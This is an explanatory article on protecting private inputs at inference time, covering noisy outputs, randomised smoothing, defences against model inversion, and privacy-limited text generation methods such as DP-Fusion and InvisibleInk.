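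A patient might photograph the same mole every day, and an app might send her doctor a noisy risk score each time. If the mole doesn't change, anyone who sees a year of scores can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of 19. The app could prevent this by reusing the first noisy score, but it would have to recognise that the photographs show the same mole. It can't do this by looking for identical files, because every new photograph is slightly different. Adding the same random number to every new score isn't safe either, because subtracting one day's score from another's would cancel the noise and reveal exactly how much the true score had changed.

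Splitting an input into parts doesn't avoid this drawback either. In ordinary differential privacy, a procedure can process separate groups of records without adding up their budgets, because only one person's record changes. At inference, every part of one person's input can change at once, so Tian and Tandon add up the budgets of the parts. They suggest using this rule to give sensitive words stronger protection. Their sum is only an upper limit, though. The Laplace method above protects all the numbers in an input with a single budget, because a total change of r is shared among them.

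### Fitting the noise to the model and the input

A global Lipschitz constant is set by a model's most sensitive point, even if most inputs are far from it. For example, a risk score might rise steeply between body mass indexes of 31 and 33 and stay almost flat elsewhere. A patient at 25 would then need much less noise than one at 32. But the amount of noise would itself reveal information, since an onlooker who saw very little noise could conclude that the patient wasn't near 32.

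Singh and colleagues address this problem with propose-test-release. The designer first proposes a limit on the Lipschitz constant near the input. The algorithm then finds how large a neighbourhood around the input stays within that limit, and halves its size so that the limit also holds around nearby inputs. Because this size depends on the private input, the algorithm adds noise to it before checking whether it is large enough. If it is, the algorithm releases the output with Laplace noise scaled to the proposed limit. Otherwise it releases nothing. Singh and colleagues used local Lipschitz constants a year before Tian and Tandon suggested them as a topic for future work.

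Designers can also make the output more accurate after adding noise. Balle and Wang point out that the noise's distribution is public, so anyone can estimate the original output from the noisy one. If the original values follow a bell curve around zero with variance w², and the noise has variance σ², multiplying each noisy value by w²/(w² + σ²) minimizes the average squared error. When σ² equals w², this halves the error. The privacy guarantee stays the same because this step only processes the output after the noise is added.

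Noise can also be reshaped so that more of it falls where it affects the model's outputs least. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) does this using the model's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each number in the input. The method limits the length of each transformed input to ρ, so no two are more than 2ρ apart, and scales the noise to that distance. The guarantee therefore covers every pair of inputs. Reshaping the noise uses none of the privacy budget because it relies only on public numbers that are the same for everyone.

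PAC privacy limits how well an attacker can infer an input drawn from a particular distribution, without requiring protection for the worst possible pair of inputs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the noise then depends on how much the outputs actually vary. A model with 1,000 outputs that nearly always rise and fall together needs far less noise than one whose outputs all vary independently. However, a designer has to know what the inputs usually look like, and a patient whose record is unlike the others isn't guaranteed the same protection.

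## Giving nearby inputs the same answer

Noise obscures a released score, but someone who sees enough noisy scores for the same person can average out the noise. A classifier that releases only a label can avoid this by giving similar people the same label. If a model would label a patient "high risk" at any age from 40 to 60, with the rest of her record unchanged, someone who sees the label can't tell from it whether she is 45 or 55, however many times they see it. Jin and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee called Robust Privacy.

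An input x has Robust Privacy with certified radius R and failure probability γ if, with probability at least 1 − γ,

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) < R,

where f is the model that produces the label and d is a chosen distance. Under Inference Privacy, a designer sets one radius r for everybody. R differs from person to person. It is large for someone whose record is far from the model's decision boundary (the line between one label and another) and close to zero for someone right beside it.

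### What an attacker can gain

Suppose an attacker picks any input x′ within R of the patient's input x. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between x and x′, runs the model on the chosen input, and shows the attacker the label. The attacker has to guess which input was used.

With probability at least 1 − γ, both inputs have the same label, so the label carries no information about the coin and the attacker is right half the time. Otherwise, the attacker might always be right. The overall chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

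(1 − γ) · ½ + γ · 1 = ½ + γ/2.

Jin and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the probability that the attacker is right, minus one half. This advantage is at most γ/2. With γ = 0.01, as in their main experiment, the attacker is right at most 50.5% of the time.

The coin toss in this argument means the attacker starts with no idea which input is real. In practice, attackers often know more. The guarantee limits only what they learn from the label, so an insurer who is already 90% sure that a patient is 45 rather than 55 will still be 90% sure after seeing a label that both ages share.

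It also differs from differential privacy at the boundary, where two patients on opposite sides always get different labels. Differential privacy with a small δ rules this out for every finite ε.

### How randomised smoothing works

To use this guarantee, a designer needs a model with stable labels and a way to prove how far the stability extends. Software can check some small neural networks exactly, in which case γ is zero, but exact checks don't work on large ones. Jin and colleagues use a version of randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed that version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture.

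The smoothed model answers a query in three steps:

1. It makes N copies of the input and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. It runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and counts the resulting labels as votes.
3. It releases the label with the most votes and keeps the counts to itself.

In theory, the smoothed model's label is the one that would win with infinitely many votes. A finite number of votes only estimates it.

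If the winning label has probability p_A on a noisy copy and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two labels asks how quickly the winning label could lose support as the input changes. Suppose the input moves by a distance t. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p_A of noisy copies of the original input, the one that loses votes fastest has a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For that classifier, the share of votes for A after the move is

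Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ).

This stays above one half while t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier loses votes more slowly, so the label can't change within that distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

With more than two labels, R also depends on the share of noisy copies that get the second most common label. If 80% get label A and 10% get the second most common label, R is 1.06σ. A simpler calculation treats all the labels other than A as one label with a 20% share and gives 0.84σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simpler calculation makes it easier to control the chance of error, because the designer has to estimate only one probability.

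Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the designer counts votes and uses a low estimate, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most γ. If the estimate is one half or less, the system abstains, returning no label. Certification can be slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. An ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

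### A certificate isn't always extra privacy

For example, a model might label everyone over 50 "high risk" and be smoothed by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 years to each age. A 60-year-old's noisy age stays above 50 with probability 0.841, so R = 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 10 years, which is exactly her distance from the threshold.

But the smoothed model also switches at 50, because most noisy ages are above 50 only when the true age is above 50. Anyone who sees her "high risk" label learns that she is over 50, with or without smoothing. Smoothing gives her a proof that her label is the same at every age from 50 to 70, but the original model already gave the same label at all those ages. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves every two-label model with a straight boundary unchanged. It can make a label less revealing only if the boundary bends or has jagged edges that the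 noise smooths away.

The service also has to keep R secret. Anyone who saw "high risk" together with a radius of 10 years could work out that the patient is 60.

### Inferring age from a risk label

Jin and colleagues also define a version for a single private fact, which they call Robust Attribute Privacy. The attacker knows every other fact in the record, written x₋₁, and sees the label y. The values of the private fact that remain possible are

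{z : f(z, x₋₁) = y}.

A certified radius R guarantees a minimum size for the set of private values the attacker can't rule out. If a patient's private value is x₁, changing only that value by less than R can't change the label, so every value between x₁ − R and x₁ + R remains possible. For example, if the certified radius for a 50-year-old is 5 years, the attacker can't rule out any age between 45 and 55.

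They tested this on a public dataset of 100,000 medical insurance records, with age as the private fact. A decision-tree model used facts such as blood pressure, laboratory results and number of medicines to predict which people were at high risk and needed extra care. About 37% of the records were labelled high-risk. The unprotected model predicted the labels with 100% accuracy on the 40% of records kept for testing, so its output was as informative as possible about the label.

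The attacker sees a "high risk" label and looks for the youngest age that would still produce it. The attacker submits the person's other facts with an age of 60. If the label is no longer "high risk", the researchers drop that record from the test. The attacker then tries age 0. If the label changes, the attacker tries 30, then 15 or 45, and keeps halving the range until it is narrower than 0.01 years, which takes about 13 queries. The interval between the youngest compatible age and 60 measures the attacker's uncertainty. The upper limit of 60 is a convention of the test, since people over 60 can also be labeled "high risk".

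The table shows results with 5,000 noisy copies per query. The noise levels are in standard deviations of each fact because the researchers put all the facts on a common scale.

| Noise (σ) | Median certified radius | Median compatible interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.50 years | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.97 years | 23.42 years | 99.86% |
| 1.0 | 14.06 years | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

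With the strongest noise, the youngest compatible age for a typical person fell from 36.5 to about 30. The attacker's interval grew by six and a half years, and accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. A model that labelled nobody "high risk" would be right 63% of the time. A middle setting, σ = 0.6, gave an interval of 27.73 years and an accuracy of 92.86%.

The first two rows show why the certified radius is a poor measure of added privacy. At σ = 0.1, a typical person had a certified radius of nearly five years, yet the attacker's interval was no wider than without smoothing.

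The test also covers only people labelled "high risk". If smoothing lowers the youngest "high risk" age from 36.5 to 30 among people who share the same other facts, anyone in that group without the label must now be under 30 instead of under 36.5. Widening the age range for one label narrows it for the other, so some people lose privacy. Researchers would have to measure the ranges for both labels to find out whether the population gained privacy overall.

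### Do more noisy copies improve privacy?

Jin and colleagues report that using more copies improves both privacy and accuracy, with longer computing time as the only drawback. At σ = 1.0, raising the number of copies (N) from 1,000 to 5,000 increased the median certified radius from 13.10 to 14.06 years, the median interval from 28.37 to 29.96 years, and accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21%. It also reduced abstentions from 8.12% to 3.63%.

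The larger radius is weak evidence for this claim, because the smoothed model is defined by infinitely many votes and doesn't depend on N. More votes can increase R simply by giving a better estimate of a probability that stays the same. Even if all N copies get the same label, the cautious estimate of p_A is only γ^(1/N), so with two labels the certified radius can't exceed

σΦ⁻¹(γ^(1/N)).

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that inputs far from the decision boundary have a certified radius much smaller than their true one.

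The reported medians at σ = 0.1 appear to sit at this ceiling. The calculation is our own and assumes that Jin and colleagues converted radii to years by multiplying by the standard deviation of age. With a standard deviation of 16 years, the figures are:

| Copies (N) | Ceiling, as a multiple of σ | Ceiling at σ = 0.1 | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.605 | 4.17 years | 4.15 years |
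| 5,000 | 3.115 | 4.98 years | 4.97 years |

A standard deviation of about 16 years is plausible for a mostly adult population, and the ratio between the two medians matches the ratio between the ceilings regardless of the standard deviation. So for at least half of the certified records, every noisy copy probably got the same label. Their radius grew by 20% because 5,000 unanimous votes are stronger evidence than 1,000.

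At σ = 1.0, the ceiling is over 40 years and doesn't affect the medians. But the winning label's share of votes, calculated back from those medians, is about 82% in both settings. Unlimited copies would raise the certified radius for that share to just under 15 years. The estimate is rough, partly because the smoothed model abstained on different numbers of people in the two settings, but it suggests that here too the larger radius came from a tighter proof, not a change in the model. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the effect of sampling as a shortfall from the radius that infinitely many samples would certify.

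The measured intervals are better evidence, because the attacker finds them by querying the model and doesn't use the certificate. With more copies, they widened by 1.6 years at σ = 1.0 and by 1.0 year at σ = 0.6. One likely reason is that more votes settle more of the close cases. A label needs about 54% of the votes to avoid an abstention with 1,000 copies, but less than 52% with 5,000. If the attacker's search treats an abstention as a lost "high risk" label, we calculate that this difference alone would add at least 0.8 years to the interval at σ = 1.0. More copies seem to give a real but modest benefit, which stops once the votes reliably identify the smoothed model's label. After that, only a different σ or a different model can widen the interval.

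Anyone comparing two systems by their certified radii should therefore check that they used the same number of copies. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that comparisons of average radius depend heavily on this number, and that easy inputs have far too much influence on the average. They also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius.

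### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee does not cover inputs further apart than R. In the age experiment at σ = 1.0, the median radius of 14.06 years is about 0.88 standard deviations, if the standard deviation of age is 16 years. A yes-or-no fact stored as 0 or 1, such as whether someone smokes, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Changing it from no to yes therefore moves the record by at least 2 standard deviations on the common scale, or by 1 if the designer leaves it unscaled. Both distances are larger than 0.88, so for a typical person in this test, the certificate would cover a moderate difference in age but not a difference in whether she smokes.

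The guarantee is similarly limited for photographs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier gave a correct label with a certified radius of at least 1 for only 37% of images, and its overall accuracy at that noise level was 57%. A distance of 1 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. If an attacker is trying to tell which of two visibly different photographs was the input, the guarantee usually wouldn't cover that pair.

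People close to a decision boundary get the least protection, because the votes are nearly tied and R is close to zero. An attacker can also learn the most about them from a small change in the input. More noise doesn't always help them. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that certified radii rise with σ only up to a point and then fall, because narrow decision regions shrink and eventually vanish. If a diagnosis applies only to a narrow range of test results, a heavily smoothed model may never give it.

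Abstentions can reveal which input was used even when the label doesn't. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can find inputs just inside the certified radius on which the system often abstains. In the earlier example with a threshold at 50 and noise of 10 years, suppose the system uses 5,000 copies and γ = 0.01. Its cautious estimate of the radius for a 60-year-old is about 9.5 years, so the guarantee covers someone aged just over 50.5. But the system abstains on that person about 30% of the time and almost never on the 60-year-old. We calculate that an attacker who can see abstentions and has to choose between the two would be right about 65% of the time. This exceeds the guarantee's limit of 50.5% because the bound of γ/2 applies to the smoothed model's ideal label, and an abstention is an extra output.

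A service can avoid this leak by always releasing the label with the most votes. In the same example, the 50.5-year-old would then get the wrong label only about 0.2% of the time. But when a person's votes are nearly tied, the label could change if the service ran the query again, and an onlooker who saw it change would know that the person was close to the boundary.

### The test on face recognition

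Jin and colleagues also tested smoothing against model inversion in its narrower sense, an attack that reconstructs faces from a recognition model's training data. The results therefore concern people whose photographs the developer used for training, and don't show how well smoothing protects a photograph that someone submits as a query.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack. The attacker starts with a synthetic face, submits many slightly altered versions of it, and uses the labels to estimate which direction leads towards the centre of the target person's region. If smoothing gives all the altered versions the same label, the attacker can't estimate that direction from them.

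The target model recognised 1,000 celebrities, and the researchers tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 of them. An attack succeeded if a separate recognition model identified the reconstructed face as the right person. The researchers compared smoothing, using 100 copies per query, with private training (DP-SGD) and with randomised response, which sometimes replaces the true label with a random wrong one.

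| Protection | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, smoothing reduced the attack's success to 4%, but accuracy was probably below 82%, since it had already fallen that far at σ = 0.08. The result at σ = 0.05 is better for practical use, as the model kept 98.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. DP-SGD gave comparable protection only with enough noise to cut accuracy to 61.7%. Randomised response hardly helped, perhaps because an attacker who combines many labels can tolerate a few wrong ones.

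This comparison covers only one attack and doesn't test either method's formal guarantee. The smoothed model released the majority label without checking whether it could certify a radius. DP-SGD ran with ε between 3 million and 115 million, which is so large that its guarantee is meaningless. Jin and colleagues argue that smaller values of ε would have reduced accuracy even further. They see the two methods as complementary, since a developer could train a model with DP-SGD and then smooth its answers, but they leave the combined guarantee to future work.

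Smoothing may also work less well against attacks that don't look for small changes in the label. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains an image generator on public photographs and the labels the target model gives them. The generator can then produce a face for any chosen label without searching near a boundary. A smoothed model that is still accurate gives most public photographs the same labels as before, so the generator would learn from much the same data. Jin and colleagues didn't test this attack, but they found a similar weakness when an attacker used a smoothed image classifier's labels to train a copy of it. The copy got worse mainly as the smoothed model became less accurate.

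## Limiting how private text influences generated text

A smoothed classifier can give similar patients the same label because it has only a few labels, but a language model writes a new text for every request, and any word in it can depend on something private. *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that lets patients use a language model to compare their symptoms with past cases. The model reads doctors' old notes, which contain names, dates and diagnoses, and patients see only what the model writes. The hospital could let the model answer directly from the notes, or have it paraphrase each note first and release only the paraphrase. Either way, the hospital wants text that is medically useful but doesn't reveal the private details.

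### Deleting words or asking the model to keep a secret

The usual precaution is to delete names, dates, places and similar details from the note before the model reads it. A program called a tagger marks them for the hospital to remove. The remaining words can still reveal what was deleted. In "____ started infliximab after her colonoscopy", the blank hides a name, but the rest shows that the patient is a woman who probably has an inflammatory bowel disease. Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, warn that such secondary details can together be enough to link a record to a person. If the hospital deleted those details too, the model would have little information left to use.

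The hospital could instead leave the note intact and instruct the model not to reveal the private details. This doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model still computes the probability of every token from the whole note. An attacker may get the model to ignore the instruction, and even a model that follows it can leak a detail through its choice of other words. Thareja and colleagues told a model to protect privacy while it paraphrased court judgments. An attacker who saw the paraphrase and five candidates for the private words picked the right candidate 63% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

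### How DP-Fusion works

Thareja and colleagues' own method, DP-Fusion, limits how much the private words can change the probability of each token:

1. A tagger or a person marks the private words and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and diagnoses.
2. The system makes a public version of the note, with blanks in place of all the private words. For each group, it also makes a version that restores only that group.
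3. The model computes next-token probabilities from the public version and from each of the other versions.
4. The system mixes each group's probabilities with the public ones, giving the private side as much weight as a preset limit allows.
5. It averages the mixtures, picks a token at random from the result, adds the token to the text and returns to step 3.

The limit applies to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. DP-Fusion uses the version of order 2:

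D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are the same. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so the system calculates it both ways and uses the larger one.

Suppose a note says that a patient has Crohn's disease, and diagnoses are the only group. The model is about to write either "chronic" or "acute". From the public version, it gives each word a probability of 0.5. When it can see the diagnosis, it gives "chronic" 0.9 and "acute" 0.1. If the private side has weight λ, the mixture is (0.5 + 0.4λ, 0.5 − 0.4λ), and the larger of its two divergences from the public probabilities is

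−ln(1 − 0.64λ²).

With a limit of 0.1, λ can be at most about 0.39, which makes the mixture about (0.65, 0.35). Seeing "chronic" then multiplies an onlooker's odds that the note contains this diagnosis by 1.3, compared with 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, without the limit.

A real vocabulary has far more than two tokens, so the system finds λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible weights. This works because the divergence never falls as λ rises, as Thareja and colleagues prove.

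### What 100 tokens cost

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that, in a family of similar methods, each token that depends on private text reveals little but adds to the total privacy loss. Bhusal and colleagues note that this loss has restricted such methods to small amounts of text.

Rényi divergences add up across tokens, so 100 tokens with a limit of 0.1 each have a total of at most 10. Converting an order-2 total into an ordinary privacy budget, ε, requires adding ln(1/δ). Thareja and colleagues set δ at 0.001, which adds 6.9 and gives an ε of 16.9.

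Their own theorem gives a higher figure. For a single group, it reduces to

ε = 4βT + ln(1/δ),

where T is the number of tokens and β is half the limit, or 0.05. For 100 tokens, ε is 20 + 6.9 = 26.9, because the theorem charges 0.2 per token instead of 0.1. Both figures are valid upper limits on how well someone can tell whether the diagnosis was in the note.

However, an attacker often knows that the note contains a diagnosis and wants to find out which one. Thareja and colleagues take their proof from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), which shows that the divergence between two mixtures can be up to four times the limit even if each mixture's divergence from the public probabilities is within the limit. Suppose a diagnosis of appendicitis would have given "acute" a probability of 0.9. Its mixture would be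 (0.35, 0.65), and the divergence between the two mixtures would be 0.35. Over 100 such tokens, ε is about 42, so neither 16.9 nor 26.9 applies to an attacker who is choosing between the two diagnoses.

Budgets this large guarantee very little privacy. At ε = 16.9, a text can be 22 million times as likely with the diagnosis as without it. If all 100 tokens were like the one in the example, an attacker could tell Crohn's disease from appendicitis more than 99% of the time. Even with a limit of 0.01, the attacker would be right about 84% of the time. Most tokens in real text depend much less on the private words, so the actual leak is usually smaller, but the limit doesn't guarantee that.

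Using more groups reduces the privacy loss for each one, because each supplies only part of the average. With eight groups and a limit of 0.1, the theorem gives a privacy loss of about 0.03 per token instead of 0.2. But the public version then dominates the average, so the text keeps less of the private content.

Thareja and colleagues found that DP-Fusion's measured privacy loss was often below the limit set for it. A hospital using DP-Fusion couldn't safely advertise the lower figure as its guarantee, because that figure depends on the private text. Flemings and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method that calculates its privacy loss from private data.

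### Attack success and text quality

Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which people had marked eight kinds of private detail. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, paraphrased each judgment in up to 900 tokens. An attacker had the model's weights, the judgment without the targeted words, and five candidates for those words. It picked the candidate that best explained the paraphrase.

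The table also shows perplexity, which measures how well each method's probabilities predict the words of the original judgment. Lower is better, and the best possible value is 1. DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding are older methods that choose each token more randomly.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, with an instruction to protect privacy | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Private words deleted | 1.46 | 27.7% |
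| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.1 | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, less random | 4.26 | 56.7% |
| DP-Prompt, more random | 8.44 | 28.7% |
| DP-Decoding, less random | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| DP-Decoding, more random | 14.15 | 15.7% |

DP-Fusion's perplexity was about six times lower than DP-Prompt's at a similar attack success rate, but hardly lower than that of simple deletion.

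Deletion is also a fairer baseline for privacy than the 20% guessing rate. A paraphrase written without the private words can't depend on them, yet the attacker still picked the right candidate 27.7% of the time. The extra success probably came from clues in the surrounding text or from candidates that weren't equally plausible. DP-Fusion had no measurable effect on the attacker's success compared with this baseline. The researchers attacked three groups of words in each judgment, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

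The gain in usefulness was small too. The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about short extracts from the judgments. Qwen answered 100% correctly from the full extracts, 47% with the private words deleted, and 51% using DP-Fusion with a limit of 0.1. Raising the limit to 10 increased the score to 99%, but attack success rose to 56%.

DP-Fusion is more useful when private words make up much of the text. Private words accounted for 56% of the characters in a set of 181 medical documents, compared with 16% in the judgments. With a limit of 10, the medical paraphrases scored 0.83 for similarity to the originals, nearly as high as unprotected paraphrases (0.84) and well above deletion (0.50). The attacks' average success rate fell from 69% without protection to 17%.

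That 17% is weak evidence of privacy, because an attacker could do better by guessing. With the same limit, the same attacks averaged 53% on the court judgments, so they may have worked badly on medical text. A limit of 10 per token also gives no meaningful formal guarantee.

For each token, the model runs once on the public version and once for each group, so eight groups require nine runs instead of one. Doing the runs in parallel keeps the wait about the same but takes about nine times the computing power and memory. Treating all the private words as one group reduces the number of runs to two.

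### Missed words and related groups

The guarantee covers only marked words. Thareja and colleagues tested three taggers on 690 mentions of people's names in the judgments. The best missed 3.9%, or about 27 mentions, and the others missed 14% and 19%. A single missed mention can reveal a name that the tagger found everywhere else.

The tagger that was best at names struggled with other details, such as reference numbers. When it replaced the hand-made marks, attack success against DP-Fusion rose to 38% with a limit of 0.01 and 43% with a limit of 0.1. Deleting the words it marked gave less protection, with attacks succeeding 51% of the time. The formal guarantee doesn't explain this difference, because the missed words remain in the public version under both methods. A hospital can reduce the risk by setting the tagger to mark any doubtful word, since marking a word unnecessarily lowers quality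 somewhat without reducing privacy.

DP-Fusion also assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. Suppose "Crohn's disease" is in the diagnosis group and "infliximab" is in the medicine group. The system limits each group's influence separately, but both make the text more likely to mention bowel problems, so a reader can learn more about the diagnosis than that group's limit alone would allow. Putting both terms in one group solves this, but only if someone notices the connection. The single-group version avoids the problem for marked words, though unmarked words can still hold clues.

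DP-Fusion substitutes one placeholder token for each token in a private passage, so that all versions of the note have the same length. Anyone who sees the public version therefore knows how long each missing passage is, which could be enough to tell "flu" from "ulcerative colitis".

### What other guarantees cover

*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) introduced DP-Prompt, which paraphrases a whole document privately without anyone having to mark the private words. The system clips every token's raw score to a range of width w, then samples a token at temperature τ. Replacing the document with any other can change each score by at most w. The numerator and denominator of a token's probability therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(w/τ), so ε is at most 2w/τ per generated token. With w = 5 and τ = 1.75, this bound is 5.7 per token,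 and the text in Thareja and colleagues' tests was already garbled. The readable paraphrases needed w = 50.

DP-Decoding, from *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022), combines the model's token probabilities, with weight λ, and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with weight 1 − λ. The paper analyses the privacy of training data, and Thareja and colleagues say that nobody has established a precise guarantee for inputs. A rough guarantee follows from the formula. In a vocabulary of V tokens, every token's probability must be between (1 − λ)/V and λ + (1 − λ)/V, whatever the input. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower is 1 + λV/(1 − λ). With V = 100,000 and λ = 0.1, this ratio is about 11,000, so ε can be as high as 9.3 per token, even though the system picks about nine tokens in ten at random.

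Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, protect one whole document in a batch. A hospital could use their method to write an invented discharge note based on eight real ones. For each token, the system does the following:

- It computes raw scores from each real note, and public scores without any note.
- It subtracts the public scores from each note's scores and cuts off any difference larger than C.
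- It averages the differences over the eight notes and adds the average to the public scores.
- It samples from a shortlist of tokens chosen using only the public scores, so the shortlist costs no privacy.

The public scores already contain the model's general knowledge of language, so only what the notes add counts against the privacy budget. In Vinod and colleagues' medical example, more than 95% of the differences were within about 1, so setting C to 1 causes little distortion. Removing one of the eight notes then changes any score by at most 1/8. At a temperature of 1 and δ = 0.001, generating 100 tokens gives an ε of about 5.4, compared with about 87 if there were only one note.

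A detail found in only one note has little influence on the generated text, so the method works best for describing what many patients have in common. Vinod and colleagues report generating good long texts with less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation, while the best earlier method needed 100 times or more.

The table compares the methods at the settings used in these examples.

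| Method | What the guarantee hides | Setting | ε for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Fusion | Whether one marked group of words was present | One group, limit 0.1 | 16.9 |
| DP-Prompt | The whole document | w = 5, τ = 1.75 | 571 |
| DP-Decoding | The whole input, by the rough bound | V = 100,000, λ = 0.1 | About 930 |
| InvisibleInk | One whole document in a batch | Eight notes, C = 1 | 5.4 |

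A lower ε in this table doesn't always mean better protection. DP-Fusion's ε of 16.9 covers only the marked words, while DP-Prompt's ε of 571 covers the whole document, including clues that a tagger would miss.

### Hiding the prompt from the provider

The methods above protect the hospital's notes from people who read the output. Other methods hide a user's prompt from the provider that runs the model.

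*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces private passages with placeholders on the user's device. Suppose a user writes, "Anna Weber has Crohn's disease. Draft a letter to her employer." The provider might receive "P1 has P2" and draft a letter containing those placeholders. The device then puts the real words back. If the model has altered a placeholder or invented a new one, the device leaves it unchanged.

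The device chooses what to replace by scoring how much each passage reveals. A passage scores highly if it looks like an address or a password, or if hiding it makes a private attribute harder to infer from the rest of the prompt. The device also estimates which passages depend on one another for their meaning, and avoids hiding a passage when that would break too many useful connections.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the provider's model, attackers recovered exact private values 4.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% when the device masked only standard patterns such as phone numbers. They inferred the type or meaning of a private detail 35% of the time, compared with 70% under the same pattern masking. These are test results and do not provide a formal privacy guarantee.

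It is unclear how much the placeholders reduce accuracy, because Gu and colleagues don't report scores for unprotected prompts. On questions from medical exams, Llama's accuracy with PromptGraph was 25%, slightly higher than with any other method in the comparison. Such questions usually have four or five options, so this is little or no better than guessing. Two other models scored about 34%.

*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for replacing words in very long documents. The user's device adds noise to each token's embedding, sends the vocabulary token closest to the noisy embedding, and keeps a private list of the changes. The provider's model reads the altered text in chunks of about 5,000 tokens, updating a short summary as it goes, and answers from the summary and the last chunk. The device then uses its list to restore the original words in the answer. Liu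 and colleagues trained the model on noisy text so that its summaries would keep the facts needed for the answer.

At ε = 7, DP-MIND's answers contained the correct answer for 76% of questions about texts of 7,000 tokens and 59% of questions about texts of 1.8 million tokens. At ε = 6, these scores fell to 56% and 39%. A model built to read up to a million tokens at once scored 46% on the shortest texts and zero on texts of 896,000 tokens.

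Its guarantee is a form of metric differential privacy, so ε = 7 limits the privacy loss per unit of distance between embeddings, and the loss adds up over every token that differs. Each occurrence of a word gets fresh noise, so if a medical record mentions a diagnosis 50 times, the provider gets 50 noisy copies to compare. The device also sends the question unaltered, so "Which painkillers are safe with Crohn's disease?" would reveal the diagnosis. The survey *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024) points out that noise on individual words can make text incoherent without hiding its broader subject.

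Both PromptGraph and DP-MIND put the private words back into the final answer. They protect the user from the provider, but anyone who sees the restored answer on the user's screen can read those words.

### Repeated questions and conversations

If the hospital's patients ask DP-Fusion for ten answers of 100 tokens each from the same note, ε rises from 16.9 to 106.9. The hospital can avoid this by paraphrasing the note once with DP-Fusion and using only the paraphrase to answer questions. Later processing can't weaken the guarantee, so further answers don't increase ε. But the paraphrase loses details: in the multiple-choice test, Qwen answered 38% of questions correctly from DP-Fusion's paraphrases, compared with 51% when DP-Fusion answered directly from the extracts.

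*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an AI assistant that sends a user's health data to other services. When the assistant added fresh noise to every reply, an attacker who combined 16 replies reduced their average estimation error from 21.8% to 6.2%. The paper's system, RootGuard, adds noise to each value once and reuses the result.

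RootGuard also handles values that depend on one another. If an assistant sends a noisy height and weight, then sends a body mass index calculated from the true figures with new noise added, the service gains more information about both true values. RootGuard calculates the index from the noisy height and weight instead, so the index reveals nothing new. In tests on eight medical formulas, its average error was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% when noise was added to each value separately under the same total privacy budget.

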